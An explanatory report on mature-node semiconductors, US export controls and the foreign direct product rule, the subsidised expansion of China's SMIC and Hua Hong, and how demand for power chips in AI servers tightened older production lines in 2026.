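# Mature-node chip self-sufficiency, export controls and the supply of AI computing power

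## What mature-node chips are and how export controls work

A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon containing transistors, which are tiny switches, and the wires that connect them. Mature-node chips, or legacy chips, are made with older manufacturing processes, usually those labelled 28 nanometres (nm) or larger. They do routine work in cars, household appliances, factory machines and power supplies. Advanced-node chips are made with newer processes that fit more transistors into the same area, and they include the AI processors used to train and run AI models. The supply of these processors largely determines how much compute, or processing capacity, AI developers have.

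In June 2014 the Chinese government issued plans for a domestic chip industry covering every stage of production. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that the plans call for Chinese factories to meet 80% of the country's demand by 2030, and counts more than $150 billion in announced state funding. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them, while leaving most trade in older technology open. This policy requires separating old technology from new, which is harder than it looks from the nanometre figures.

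### What the nanometre label means

A process node is a set of design rules and manufacturing techniques for making a chip. The number in its name used to be the size of the finest features the process could draw. In the mid-1990s, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Status of Moore's Law*, a 0.35-micrometre (350 nm) process could draw features as small as 0.35 micrometres. That size determined the length of the transistor's gate, the electrode that switches it on and off. Engineers typically made features 30% smaller with each generation, so a transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and twice as many fitted on the same silicon.

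Node names later stopped matching the chips' real dimensions. *The Node Is Nonsense*, by the journalist Samuel Moore, gives several examples. Transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates, because chipmakers were shrinking the gate faster than everything else. Intel's 22 nm node of 2011 had 26 nm gates, and half the distance from one wire to the next was 40 nm. At the 5 nm node, the distance from one gate to the next is 48 nm, and from one wire to the next 36 nm. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran, told Moore that by 2011 the number had "absolutely no meaning" as a dimension.

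The nanometre label still ranks one company's processes by generation, but it is a poor guide for comparing two companies. WikiChip's *Technology Node* attributes the label's loss of exact meaning partly to marketing. This imprecision also affects export rules written in nanometres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) replaced a nanometre threshold for advanced memory with measures of cell area and density, because manufacturers could pack memory more tightly without crossing the old threshold.

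### Why older nodes stay in use

The average car contains over 1,700 chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, a survey of US companies. Few of those chips would gain much from smaller transistors. A power-management chip has to withstand voltages and currents that would destroy the smallest transistors, so its circuits cannot shrink far. The controller in a washing machine or a car window does very little computing. The equipment in older factories is often paid off, which keeps prices low, and carmakers are reluctant to replace a part that has passed long reliability tests.

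Chipmakers therefore use different nodes for different products. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker that stopped pursuing smaller nodes in 2018, makes power-management chips at 40 and 55 nm, radio parts for 5G phones at 45 nm, and car controllers at 90 to 180 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC*. Factories still make many power chips on 8-inch silicon discs, called wafers. Newer factories use 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area.

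### Where "mature" ends

Most industry and subsidy definitions put the boundary for mature-node chips at 28 nm. The Congressional Research Service gives the usual range as "22nm or 28 nm and larger". The CHIPS Act, the US subsidy law of 2022, bars companies it funds from expanding advanced chipmaking in China. NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) implements the ban and makes exceptions for certain plants producing legacy chips. A logic chip, which processes data, does not qualify as legacy if it is newer than the 28 nm generation. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Commerce Finalizes National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Incentives Program* (2023), the test for a logic chip with flat transistors is whether their gate length is under 28 nm, although the names of chip generations had stopped matching gate length years earlier.

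US controls on chipmaking tools draw the line for logic chips lower, at 16/14 nm. Both lines have a physical basis. At 28 nm, a chipmaker can print even the finest layers with a single exposure to light, but smaller nodes require repeated exposures. At 16/14 nm, most manufacturers also switched from flat transistors to ones with a raised fin. Chinese policy, unlike either US line, treats 28 nm as advanced and encourages investment in it accordingly.

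Processes at 22 and 20 nm fall between the two US thresholds. GlobalFoundries' main product line, a 22 nm process for car radar and low-power devices, is neither "advanced" under the tool controls nor "legacy" under the subsidy rule. Anyone who calculates a country's share of mature-node production has to decide whether to include such chips, and that decision changes both the country's output figure and the world total.

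The unit of measurement matters at least as much. In 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, mature-node chips made up 88% of chip sales by number but only 40% by value, and they account for about 60% of production capacity. China's position looks strong or weak depending on the measure. Chinese companies held 31.5% of the market for chips between 28 and 65 nm in 2023, up from 18% in 2020. Yet the three largest Chinese foundries together took only about 8.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準*. Their share peaked at about 9.7% in 2022. The two figures are compatible because revenue across all nodes includes expensive AI processors, which account for most of the recent growth.

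Ownership can also cause confusion, because counts of Chinese chips may or may not include those from foreign-owned factories in China. Chinese-owned foundries made about 2.8% of the chips in the products that BIS surveyed, and 1.3% by value. But products accounting for 66% of sales contained, or probably contained, at least one of these chips. That share rose to 84% when BIS included chips from foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of Samsung and Texas Instruments.

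### From design to server

An AI processor such as Nvidia's H200 begins as a design. American companies lead this step. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, put the American share of world chip-design revenue at 46% in 2021. Nvidia has no factory for its processors, so it sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips from other companies' designs in factories called fabs.

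Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the dominant foundry. Its share of the foundry market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The research firm IDC uses a wider definition of the market, which also includes packaging companies and firms making their own non-memory chips, and expects TSMC to have 44% of it in 2026, according to IT-Online's *AI boom propels foundry 2.0 market to $360bn* (2026). Samsung of South Korea is the second-largest foundry and SMIC of China is the third.

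Inside the fab, machines build up the chip layer by layer on a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch away or add material according to the pattern. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography typically uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Its immersion version puts a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which focuses the light more tightly and allows smaller patterns. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses 13.5 nm light and produces finer patterns in fewer steps. ASML, a Dutch company, is the leading maker of lithography machines and the only maker of EUV machines. It has sold no EUV machines to China. A finished wafer holds many copies of the chip, each called a die, and the share of dies that work is called the yield.

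The processor also needs fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly enough. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung lead in making it. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory. TSMC leads in this step with a method called CoWoS, and the Taiwanese company ASE is another large supplier. CoWoS commonly sets the dies on an interposer, a slice of silicon with fine wiring that connects them. Mature-node lines can make interposers, and *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging* (Liang, 2026) describes them as a fast-growing market for older capacity. Manufacturers, the largest of which is Taiwan's Foxconn, then mount the packaged processors in servers with power supplies, network parts and many smaller chips.

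### How a US export control works

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the American system, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. In many cases, that number and the destination are enough to determine whether a licence is needed.

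BIS also publishes the standard it uses to judge licence applications. Under case-by-case review, officials assess each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. They can still grant a licence, but Mondaq's *Commerce Expands EAR End User Controls With New 50 Percent Rule* calls the usual result an effective export ban.

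The Entity List names organisations that need a licence to receive specified US-controlled goods, including goods that others in the same country can buy freely. A committee of government agencies adds an organisation when it reasonably believes that the organisation is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or is at significant risk of becoming involved. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* notes that the typical policy is to deny licence applications for listed parties, or to presume denial, and that exporters to those parties also lose most of the standing exemptions from licensing.

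The foreign direct product rule can extend US export controls to items made abroad, such as a machine built in Europe, if American technology, software or equipment went into making them. The rule has several versions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the Entity List version in August 2020 for companies related to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design group, according to Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign Produced Items*. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, a set of official answers to exporters, explains that this version has two tests, one for the product and one for what the seller knows about the recipient.

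Suppose a Dutch company sells a DUV lithography machine to a Chinese fab and ships it from the Netherlands to China without sending it through the United States. The fab is on the Entity List, and its entry carries a "footnote 5" designation, which BIS introduced in December 2024 for organisations that support, or could support, China's production of advanced-node chips. Dutch export law applies whether or not US controls do, and the Dutch government may require its own licence.

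The first test under US law is the product test. The machine meets it if it is a listed type of chipmaking equipment and a product of specified American technology. It also meets the test if it contains a part made with equipment of American origin, and a lithography machine contains many control chips. BIS found American tools to be so common in the world's fabs that it presumes every chip was made with at least one. Even one chip in the machine is therefore a warning sign that the seller must resolve before shipping. The knowledge test is easily met here because the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer is a footnote 5 company.

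Although both tests are met, the Dutch company needs no US licence. The December 2024 rule generally exempts exports from a group of allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments have the authority to control such tools themselves. The Dutch government therefore decides whether this machine can be exported. If the same company shipped from a warehouse in Singapore, it would need a US licence for certain classes of tool. BIS would then apply the review policy in the fab's Entity List entry. Unless the entry provides otherwise, BIS would consider the application case by case if the fab could get an equivalent foreign machine that needs no US licence.

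If the fab were not on the Entity List, a companion rule would still cover the most sensitive types of tool going to any buyer in China, with a similar exemption for allied exporters. For many other US-controlled items, whether the restrictions apply would depend on what the fab produces, and the 16/14 nm line is used here.

### Four links to AI compute

Mature-node production affects the supply of AI compute in four ways. Fabs can use many of the same tools for older and newer chips, and experts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that technology overlaps by up to 80% from one node to the next. AI servers need mature-node chips alongside their processors, especially to manage power, and Evertiq's *Mature-node foundry prices set to rise as AI demand tightens capacity* (2026) reports that this demand is helping to fill older production lines. Mature-node sales give chipmakers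 income and manufacturing experience that they can apply to advanced chips. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) finds, however, that China's foundries now earn money at mature nodes but have not closed the gap in lithography. Countries that depend on another country's mature-node chips give its government leverage over them, a risk that the US Trade Representative's *Notice of Action* (2025) cites against China.

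## China's expansion of mature-node production: SMIC and Hua Hong

SMIC and Hua Hong, both based in Shanghai, are China's two largest foundries. They make mostly mature-node chips, although SMIC also makes Huawei's AI processors on 7 nm lines. In early 2023 about a third of SMIC's capacity was idle. By the autumn of 2026 its fabs were nearly full and it was raising prices. SMIC kept adding capacity throughout this period, with help from the state.

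### Made in China 2025 and the Big Fund

The Chinese government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014, a few months after it issued its plans for a domestic chip industry. Made in China 2025, a wider industrial plan issued in May 2015, called for China to rely less on imports of chips and other products. The fund's first phase raised about 139 billion yuan, and its second, in 2019, raised about 204 billion. The third phase, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), about as much as the first two combined. Investors in the third phase include the finance ministry and the large state-owned banks.

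The Big Fund buys shares in chip companies and in individual plants, and can sell those shares later. Because US controls mostly did not cover older technology, this money could most easily be turned into working capacity at mature-node fabs.

### How support reaches a fab

Grants are the most visible form of support. SMIC's *Announcement of 2024 Annual Results* (2025) lists $401.6 million of government funding as income for 2024. Companies usually spread a grant for machinery over the years they use it, so this is not the same as the cash SMIC received that year. SMIC classed less than half of this, $187.7 million, as non-recurring, so it evidently regards the rest as regular income.

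Tax relief depends on the node. SMIC's *Annual Report 2020* describes a July 2020 rule under which an eligible chipmaker producing at 28 nm or below pays no income tax for ten years. One producing at 65 nm or below pays none for five years and half the standard rate for another five. Both periods start in the first profitable year after the company has offset its past losses. Companies can also import equipment for approved projects duty-free. The 28 nm threshold gives foundries a strong reason to build at that node.

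State funds also take minority stakes in the companies that own new fabs. According to Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Annual Report 2020*, the company owned 51% of its fab in Wuxi, the Big Fund 29% and a Wuxi investment company 20%. Hua Hong therefore controlled the fab and counted all of the fab's sales as its own. Unlike loans, equity investments carry no interest and have no repayment date.

SMIC uses the same arrangement on a larger scale. At the end of 2024 it owned 51% of one of its Beijing subsidiaries and 55% of its Shenzhen subsidiary. Minority owners held $11.3 billion of the group's equity, and SMIC's own shareholders held $20.6 billion. New fabs tend to lose money at first because depreciation (the yearly charge for machines losing value) begins before the lines are full. Minority owners bear part of those losses. In 2020 the minority owners lost $46 million, while SMIC's own shareholders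 made $716 million. In 2024 the minority owners earned $237 million, a return of about 2%. Few private investors would commit money for years at that return, although SMIC's own shareholders earned only 2.4% that year.

These stakes now bring in more money than the grants do. UDN's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元* (2026) reports an analysis of SMIC's accounts by Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore. Minority shareholders put $1.92 billion into SMIC's subsidiaries in 2025, about four times that year's grants. The Big Fund's second phase added $558 million in the first half of 2026.

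### From idle lines to a shortage

Most of a fab's costs are fixed, because the owner pays for the machines whether or not they run. Depreciation and amortisation alone came to 42% of SMIC's revenue in 2023. Profit therefore depends heavily on utilisation, the share of capacity in use.

The pandemic chip boom was ending by the third quarter of 2022. SMIC's utilisation fell five percentage points to 92.1%, according to TechInsights' *SMIC Reports 2022 Third Quarter Results* (2022), though its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was still 38.9%. SMIC forecast that revenue would fall 13% to 15% in the following quarter. It blamed weak demand for phones and consumer electronics, and said some customers needed time to interpret the new US export rules.

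SMIC's utilisation had fallen to 68.1% by the first quarter of 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). It recovered to about 77% in the second half of the year, according to DIGITIMES. Revenue for 2023 fell 13% to $6.32 billion, and gross margin dropped from 38.0% to 19.3%. In its *Announcement of 2023 Annual Results* (2024), SMIC attributed the fall to weak demand, customers' large stocks of chips, fierce competition and rising depreciation. It still spent $7.6 billion on plant and equipment that year, more than its revenue.

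Sales volume recovered well before prices did. SMIC shipped 37% more wafers in 2024 than in 2023, but its average revenue per wafer, in 8-inch equivalents, fell from about $988 to $933, and then to about $907 in 2025. A change in product mix may explain some of the decline, but Tom's Hardware notes reports from early 2025 that SMIC and Hua Hong were cutting mature-node prices to defend their market share as new Chinese fabs opened. SMIC's production cost per wafer also fell in 2024, but by less than the price, so its margin shrank even though its fabs were much busier.

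| SMIC | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.32 billion | $8.03 billion | $9.33 billion |
| Average utilisation | 75% | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Monthly capacity at year-end (8-inch equivalents) | 806,000 | 948,000 | 1,059,000 |
| Gross margin | 19.3% | 18.0% | 21.0% |
| Operating profit | $358 million | $474 million | $1,110 million |
| Recognised subsidies | $364 million | $402 million | $473 million |
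| Operating profit less subsidies | –$6 million | $72 million | $637 million |

SMIC's utilisation passed 90% in the third quarter of 2024, according to The Standard's *SMIC net jumps 58pc on record revenue*. A year later it reached 95.8%, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Posts 29% Year-on-Year Jump in Q3 Profit* (2025). In the last quarter of 2025, revenue rose 12.8% from a year earlier, but higher depreciation from new fabs cut gross margin by 3.4 points to 19.2%, according to Caixin Global's *SMIC revenue rises as profit slips on expansion costs* (2026).

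SMIC then raised prices by about 10% in December 2025, negotiated further rises in February 2026 for products in short supply, and raised prices again for wafers processed in the third quarter. The Standard reports that SMIC had revenue of $3.19 billion, utilisation of 97.3% and a gross margin of 29.9% that quarter. Customers in China provided 90.8% of sales. Part of the demand came from power chips for AI servers, and industrial and car chips also sold well. SMIC expects its margin to fall to between 26% and 28% in the fourth quarter.

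Hua Hong recovered similarly. In the second quarter of 2026, its utilisation reached 102.8% and its revenue reached a record $717.5 million. Utilisation can exceed 100% because foundries calculate capacity for a standard mix of products and a normal maintenance schedule. The company's president, Bai Peng, credited demand for AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). For the third quarter, Feng (2026) reports revenue of $987 million and a gross margin of 24.6%, up 7.6 percentage points from a year earlier. China provided 77% of sales, a smaller share than at SMIC.

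Much of Hua Hong's jump between those two quarters came from buying Huali Microelectronics, a sister company with a 12-inch fab. The purchase was completed in the third quarter. Hua Hong reported 20% growth from a year earlier, which implies year-earlier revenue of about $820 million. Its own revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was only about $566 million, so the comparison almost certainly includes Huali in both years. The purchase did not add to China's total capacity.

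### How much of SMIC's profit is subsidy

In 2023 SMIC reported an operating profit of $357.7 million, which included $363.6 million of government funding. Without that funding, it would have made an operating loss of about $6 million. Its final profit for the year was $1.12 billion, mainly because it earned $737 million in interest on its deposits and $263 million in other gains, so that figure overstates how profitable its chip business was.

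Tung calculates that SMIC recognised $2.72 billion in subsidies from 2018 to 2025, equal to 5.8% of its revenue and 49% of its operating profit over the period. Subtracting the subsidies would turn its operating profit into a loss in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2023.

SMIC's accounts largely support Tung, who as a Taiwanese official has an interest in stressing Chinese subsidies. His subsidy figures for 2023 and 2025 match the company's annual reports. His 2022 figure of $289 million equals SMIC's other operating income of $335 million minus a $46 million gain on the sale of equipment and other assets. The accounts are also consistent with his result for 2020, when SMIC's operating profit of $312 million was less than its other operating income of $364 million, most of which is normally government funding.

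Tung's ratio implies that SMIC made about $5.55 billion in operating profit from 2018 to 2025. SMIC's reported operating profits for 2020 to 2025 add up to $5.48 billion, which leaves roughly $70 million for 2018 and 2019 combined. That is less than half of the $157 million in subsidies that Tung gives for 2018 alone.

The share varied widely around the 49% average. Subsidies equalled 16% of operating profit in the boom of 2022, 102% in 2023 and 43% in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, SMIC's other operating income equalled 22% of operating profit, but the full-year share may be higher because 43% of such income in 2025 came in the last quarter. Tung stresses that SMIC can make money without grants when demand is strong. His subtraction is a simplification, because SMIC might have spent less on research if it had received less money for it.

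Tax relief follows the opposite pattern, since an exemption is worth more when profits are larger. It saved SMIC $476 million in 2022, well above that year's grants, but only $143 million in 2024. Grants therefore help SMIC through slumps, while tax relief lets it keep more of its profits in booms.

### China's share of mature-node production

Estimates of China's share differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. The Polish newspaper Parkiet reports two of the most common forecasts, one from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade body.

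| What the estimate counts | Year | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature-node capacity | 2023 | 34% | Parkiet |
| Mature-node capacity | 2027 (forecast) | 47% | Parkiet |
| Production at 28 nm and above | 2032 (forecast) | 37% | SIA, in Parkiet |
| Chinese companies' share of the market for 28–65 nm chips | 2023 | 31.5% | Congressional Research Service |
| Three largest Chinese foundries' share of foundry revenue, all nodes | Second quarter of 2026 | 8.5% | UDN |

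The SIA's forecast is ten points lower than the 47% forecast, even though it is for a later year. The 47% forecast seems to count only foundries, while the SIA probably also counts companies that make chips of their own design. The 47% forecast gives Taiwan 36% and the United States 4%, whereas the SIA gives them 25% and 10%. Counting only foundries would raise Taiwan's share and lower the American one, because Taiwan's chipmakers are mostly foundries and many American mature-node chips come from companies such as Texas Instruments, which make their own designs.

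DSET, a Taiwanese think tank that Parkiet quotes, expects Chinese companies to build almost half of the mature-node capacity added worldwide over three to five years. This share of new capacity can be confused with China's share of total capacity, which would rise only slowly. If China started at 34% of the total and built exactly half of all new capacity, world capacity would have to grow more than fivefold before China's share reached 47%. For the 47% forecast to hold, China would therefore have to build most of the new capacity, or other countries would have to close many older lines.

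A claim circulated in late 2026 that China makes two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, but it had no clear published basis. It could be consistent with the lower estimates if it covers only the 28 nm node, where Chinese tax rules encourage investment, and counts foreign-owned fabs in China, such as TSMC's in Nanjing. Even if correct, it does not apply to mature-node chips as a whole.

### Why SMIC's share of foundry revenue stayed flat

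SMIC's revenue grew by 48% between 2023 and 2025, but its share of world foundry revenue hardly changed. TrendForce, as reported by UDN, put the share at 5.3% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023, 5.7% in 2024 and 5.3% in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 5.4%.

The rest of the market was growing just as quickly. Dividing SMIC's revenue by its market share gives world foundry revenue of about $117 billion in 2023 and $176 billion in 2025. SMIC accounted for $3 billion of that $59 billion increase. Tung attributes most of the growth to the advanced nodes used for AI and high-performance computing, which TSMC dominates. SMIC's average revenue per 8-inch-equivalent wafer was $907 in 2025, or about $2,000 per 12-inch wafer. A wafer of AI processors sells for many times as much. TSMC's gross margin is above 65%, more than double SMIC's.

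SMIC has nevertheless gained on the foundries other than TSMC. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC held 72.5% of the market and SMIC held 5.4%, about a fifth of what TSMC did not hold. SMIC's share of the whole market was almost the same in 2022, but it was a smaller fraction of the non-TSMC market because TSMC's share was smaller then.

### The overcapacity debate

Critics see China's expansion as subsidised overcapacity that could drive foreign chipmakers out of business. DSET warns that important American and Taiwanese companies could collapse unless governments act, and calls the next four years decisive. Chris Miller of the American Enterprise Institute says China is pressing carmakers and other manufacturers to use Chinese-made chips. He expects those chips to spread into Western supply chains even if Chinese companies buy them first.

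SMIC's conduct in 2023 supports part of this case. Price cuts in a slump are weak evidence that a company is trying to hurt its rivals, because any price above the cost of materials, power and labour helps a fab with idle capacity pay for its machines. SMIC's spending was more unusual, because it exceeded the company's annual revenue on expansion alone while a quarter of its capacity stood idle. SMIC could spend this much because state investors shared the cost and accepted low returns.

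Others see the expansion as replacing imports in a very large home market, and SMIC's sales figures fit this reading better. Chinese customers provided 74% of SMIC's revenue in 2022, 80% in 2023 and 85% in 2024, and the share passed 90% in 2026. Between 2023 and 2024, SMIC's sales in China rose by $1.74 billion, slightly more than its total sales did, while sales to American customers fell by $42 million. A foundry undercutting its rivals abroad would normally gain foreign customers. Hsiao likewise attributes the strong results of early 2026 largely to Chinese customers buying from Chinese fabs. SMIC maintains that China's chip industry still cannot meet domestic demand, though it has an obvious interest in that view.

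The growth in China's chip exports is poor evidence that Chinese foundries were flooding foreign markets with cheap mature-node chips. Exports rose 99.1% by value in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Global Times (2026), a state-run newspaper. The same article cites a forecast that world chip sales will grow by 90% in 2026, with memory accounting for much of the increase. China's exports were therefore growing only slightly faster than the market, and rising memory prices probably explain much of the gain.

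The shortage of 2026 weakens the charge of overcapacity but does not disprove it. SMIC's new lines filled up partly because of an AI boom that few people foresaw when it ordered the machines. Tom's Hardware argues that the main reason was US export controls, which cut Chinese AI companies off from TSMC, and that demand for SMIC's chips depends largely on policy. The price rises do not show that SMIC had driven out its competitors and was exploiting their absence, since TSMC was reportedly raising prices too.

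Import replacement can seriously damage foreign companies whether or not Beijing intends to harm them. Roy Chun Lee of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taiwan thinks Taiwanese exports to China could fall sharply within five years as mainland companies buy fewer older chips from the island. There is strong evidence that Chinese foundries receive subsidies and are taking over sales in their home market, but much less evidence of a plan to bankrupt foreign rivals.

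SMIC spent $8.1 billion on expansion in 2025 and planned to spend about the same in 2026, according to TrendForce. In the next downturn, it will have far more capacity to fill than in 2023 and a stronger incentive to look for customers abroad.

### Who pays for the expansion

Profits from mature-node chips could help fund China's AI chips, but SMIC's operations do not generate enough cash to cover its existing investment. In 2024 they generated $3.2 billion, while SMIC spent $7.7 billion on plant and equipment. Borrowing, cash reserves and outside shareholders had to cover the difference. According to Yicai Global's *Increased depreciation, lower capacity utilization, SMIC's 2023 net profit fell*, SMIC lists capital from minority shareholders among its main sources of funds.

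SMIC reports its whole business as a single segment, so outsiders cannot see how much of the income from older lines goes into newer ones. The ownership of its subsidiaries better indicates who finances its advanced production. SMIC set up SMIC Southern, in Shanghai, for processes of 14 nm and below, and holds a smaller stake in it than in any of its other manufacturing subsidiaries. At the end of 2024 SMIC owned 38.5% of SMIC Southern, and outside investors, including the Big Fund, owned the rest.

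## The mature-node chips inside AI servers

AI demand reached SMIC's older production lines because an AI processor cannot run without many simpler chips that convert its power, control its cooling and help carry its data to other processors. In 2026 buyers began to run short of these chips.

### What surrounds the processor

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 puts 72 AI processors in one server rack. Some other chips in such a system, including the central processors and network switches, also need advanced nodes. The table lists the main groups of chips that do not, with their typical process ranges. Individual products can fall outside these ranges.

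| Part | What it does | Usual process | Suppliers include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-management chips | Set and monitor the voltage of each supply | 90–350 nm | Monolithic Power Systems, Infineon, Renesas, Texas Instruments |
| Power switches | Turn current on and off hundreds of thousands of times a second | Specialised power processes, often on 8-inch wafers | Infineon, Onsemi, Vishay |
| Board-management controller | Lets operators monitor and restart the server remotely | 28–40 nm | Aspeed, Nuvoton |
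| Programmable logic | Switches parts on in the right order and checks start-up code | 28–40 nm | Lattice, AMD, Altera |
| Microcontrollers and motor drivers | Run fans, pumps and power supplies | 40–180 nm | STMicroelectronics, Microchip, Infineon |
| Drivers and amplifiers in optical transceivers | Help turn electrical signals into light and back | 45–180 nm | Macom, Semtech, Marvell |
| Small flash memories | Hold the start-up code | 45–75 nm | Winbond, Macronix, GigaDevice |
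| Sensors | Measure temperature and current | 130 nm and larger | Texas Instruments, Allegro, Infineon |

Many power-management chips use a process called BCD, which puts precise analogue circuits, digital logic and high-voltage switches on the same chip.

Power parts are by far the most numerous. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said in August 2026 that a system with 72 processors needs 16,000 power-related chips, or about 220 per processor, according to Nikkei Asia's *China's SMIC says AI "spillover effects" boosting peripheral chip prices*. The count covers the whole rack, including memory, storage drives, cooling motors and optical links. Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Trans): Price hikes lift GPM, depreciation still a drag* (2026), translated notes from the same call, uses "components" where Nikkei Asia uses "chips", so the total may include very simple parts. Zhao was also describing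 the market for his own company's products.

### Why power delivery needs so many chips

Electricity enters the rack at 400 to 480 volts and reaches the processor at less than one volt. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026) describes the usual steps. A power supply in the rack converts the incoming alternating current to direct current at about 400 volts, then lowers it to around 48 volts. On the server board, one converter lowers the voltage to 12 volts, and another lowers it to the 0.6 to 0.8 volts that the processor's core uses.

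Current equals power divided by voltage. A 1,000-watt processor running at 0.8 volts therefore draws 1,000 ÷ 0.8 = 1,250 amperes, if all its power arrives at that voltage. Delivering the same power takes 83 amperes at 12 volts and 21 amperes at 48 volts.

The heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current. Suppose the path to the processor has a resistance of 0.1 milliohm. At 1,250 amperes it would waste 156 watts and use up 0.125 of the 0.8 volts. At 21 amperes it would waste about 0.04 watts. Designers therefore keep the voltage high over as much of the path as possible and make the last conversion right beside the processor.

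In that last converter, a pair of power switches connects the 12-volt supply for about one-fifteenth of the time, and a coil and capacitors smooth the pulses into a steady 0.8 volts. One pair cannot carry 1,250 amperes. If each pair carries 50, the processor needs 25 pairs in parallel, with a controller to stagger their pulses and share the load among them.

The supply must also respond very quickly. According to Zahner and colleagues, a processor's current can change by 2,000 amperes in a microsecond as it goes from idle to full load, while its voltage should stay within 5% to 10% of the target. A 5% band at 0.8 volts allows a dip of 0.04 volts. For a sudden rise of 1,000 amperes, the supply path's impedance (its total opposition to changing current) must therefore stay below 0.04 ÷ 1,000 ohms, or 0.04 milliohms. Engineers meet this limit with layers of capacitors and regulators placed as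 close to the processor as possible. Zahner and colleagues expect processor current to reach 2,000 amperes by 2028, which would require more or larger power switches.

### How AI demand tightened older production lines

Tom's Hardware reports that Zhao attributed SMIC's growth in the second quarter of 2026 mostly to AI-related chips other than central processors and GPUs (the type of AI processor Nvidia sells). He named logic chips, BCD power-management parts and components for optical transceivers, all of them in short supply.

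SMIC's published figures do not show whether Zhao is right. Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC's AI supporting chips grew by around 40% in the quarter. In Dolphin Research's notes, the 40% covers those chips together with chips for computers and tablets, and SMIC says it cannot yet separate AI products from industrial and car products. Computer and tablet chips and industrial and car chips each grew by about 40% from the previous quarter. Based on their shares of revenue, these two categories supplied a little under 60% of SMIC's growth. If the AI supporting chips fall mainly within them, AI would have to account for close to nine-tenths of their combined increase for Zhao's "mostly" to be correct.

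Hua Hong's president, Bai Peng, said AI was increasing demand for more than half of the end products that use the company's chips, according to 第一财经's *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩，四季度量价齐升趋势有望延续* (2026). Hua Hong raised its prices by an average of 10% to 15% in 2026 and expects them to rise further in 2027.

Foundries outside China raised prices too. TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026) reports an average increase of 5% to 15% for 8-inch wafers between the first and second quarters. Prices for some 12-inch mature-node processes were starting to rise by 5% to 10% by mid-year. Taiwan's UMC confirmed price rises early in 2026, mainly on its less profitable products, according to GMT8 Press. TSMC reportedly plans a single-digit increase for 2027 that would extend to mature nodes. A Taiwanese newspaper cited by TrendForce attributes this to AI demand for power chips.

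Part of the squeeze came from the supply side. TSMC and Samsung have been closing 8-inch capacity to focus on more profitable work, and TrendForce's *Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts* (2026) projected that world 8-inch capacity would shrink by 2.4% in 2026. Over the same period, average utilisation at the ten largest foundries' 8-inch fabs rose from around 80% to 88%. If capacity had not changed, the increase in output would have raised utilisation to about 86%, so the closures account for roughly two of the eight points. The rest came from foundries processing about 7% more wafers.

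Some of those extra wafers went into stockpiles. Computer makers ordered power chips early because they feared that AI servers would take the capacity, and SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) acknowledges that some customers built up inventory in advance. *China power chip makers raise prices* (Li, 2026) lists rising material costs, along with AI servers and tight capacity, as reasons Chinese suppliers ended years of price wars. AI was probably the largest single cause of the shortage, but the price rises do not reflect AI demand alone.

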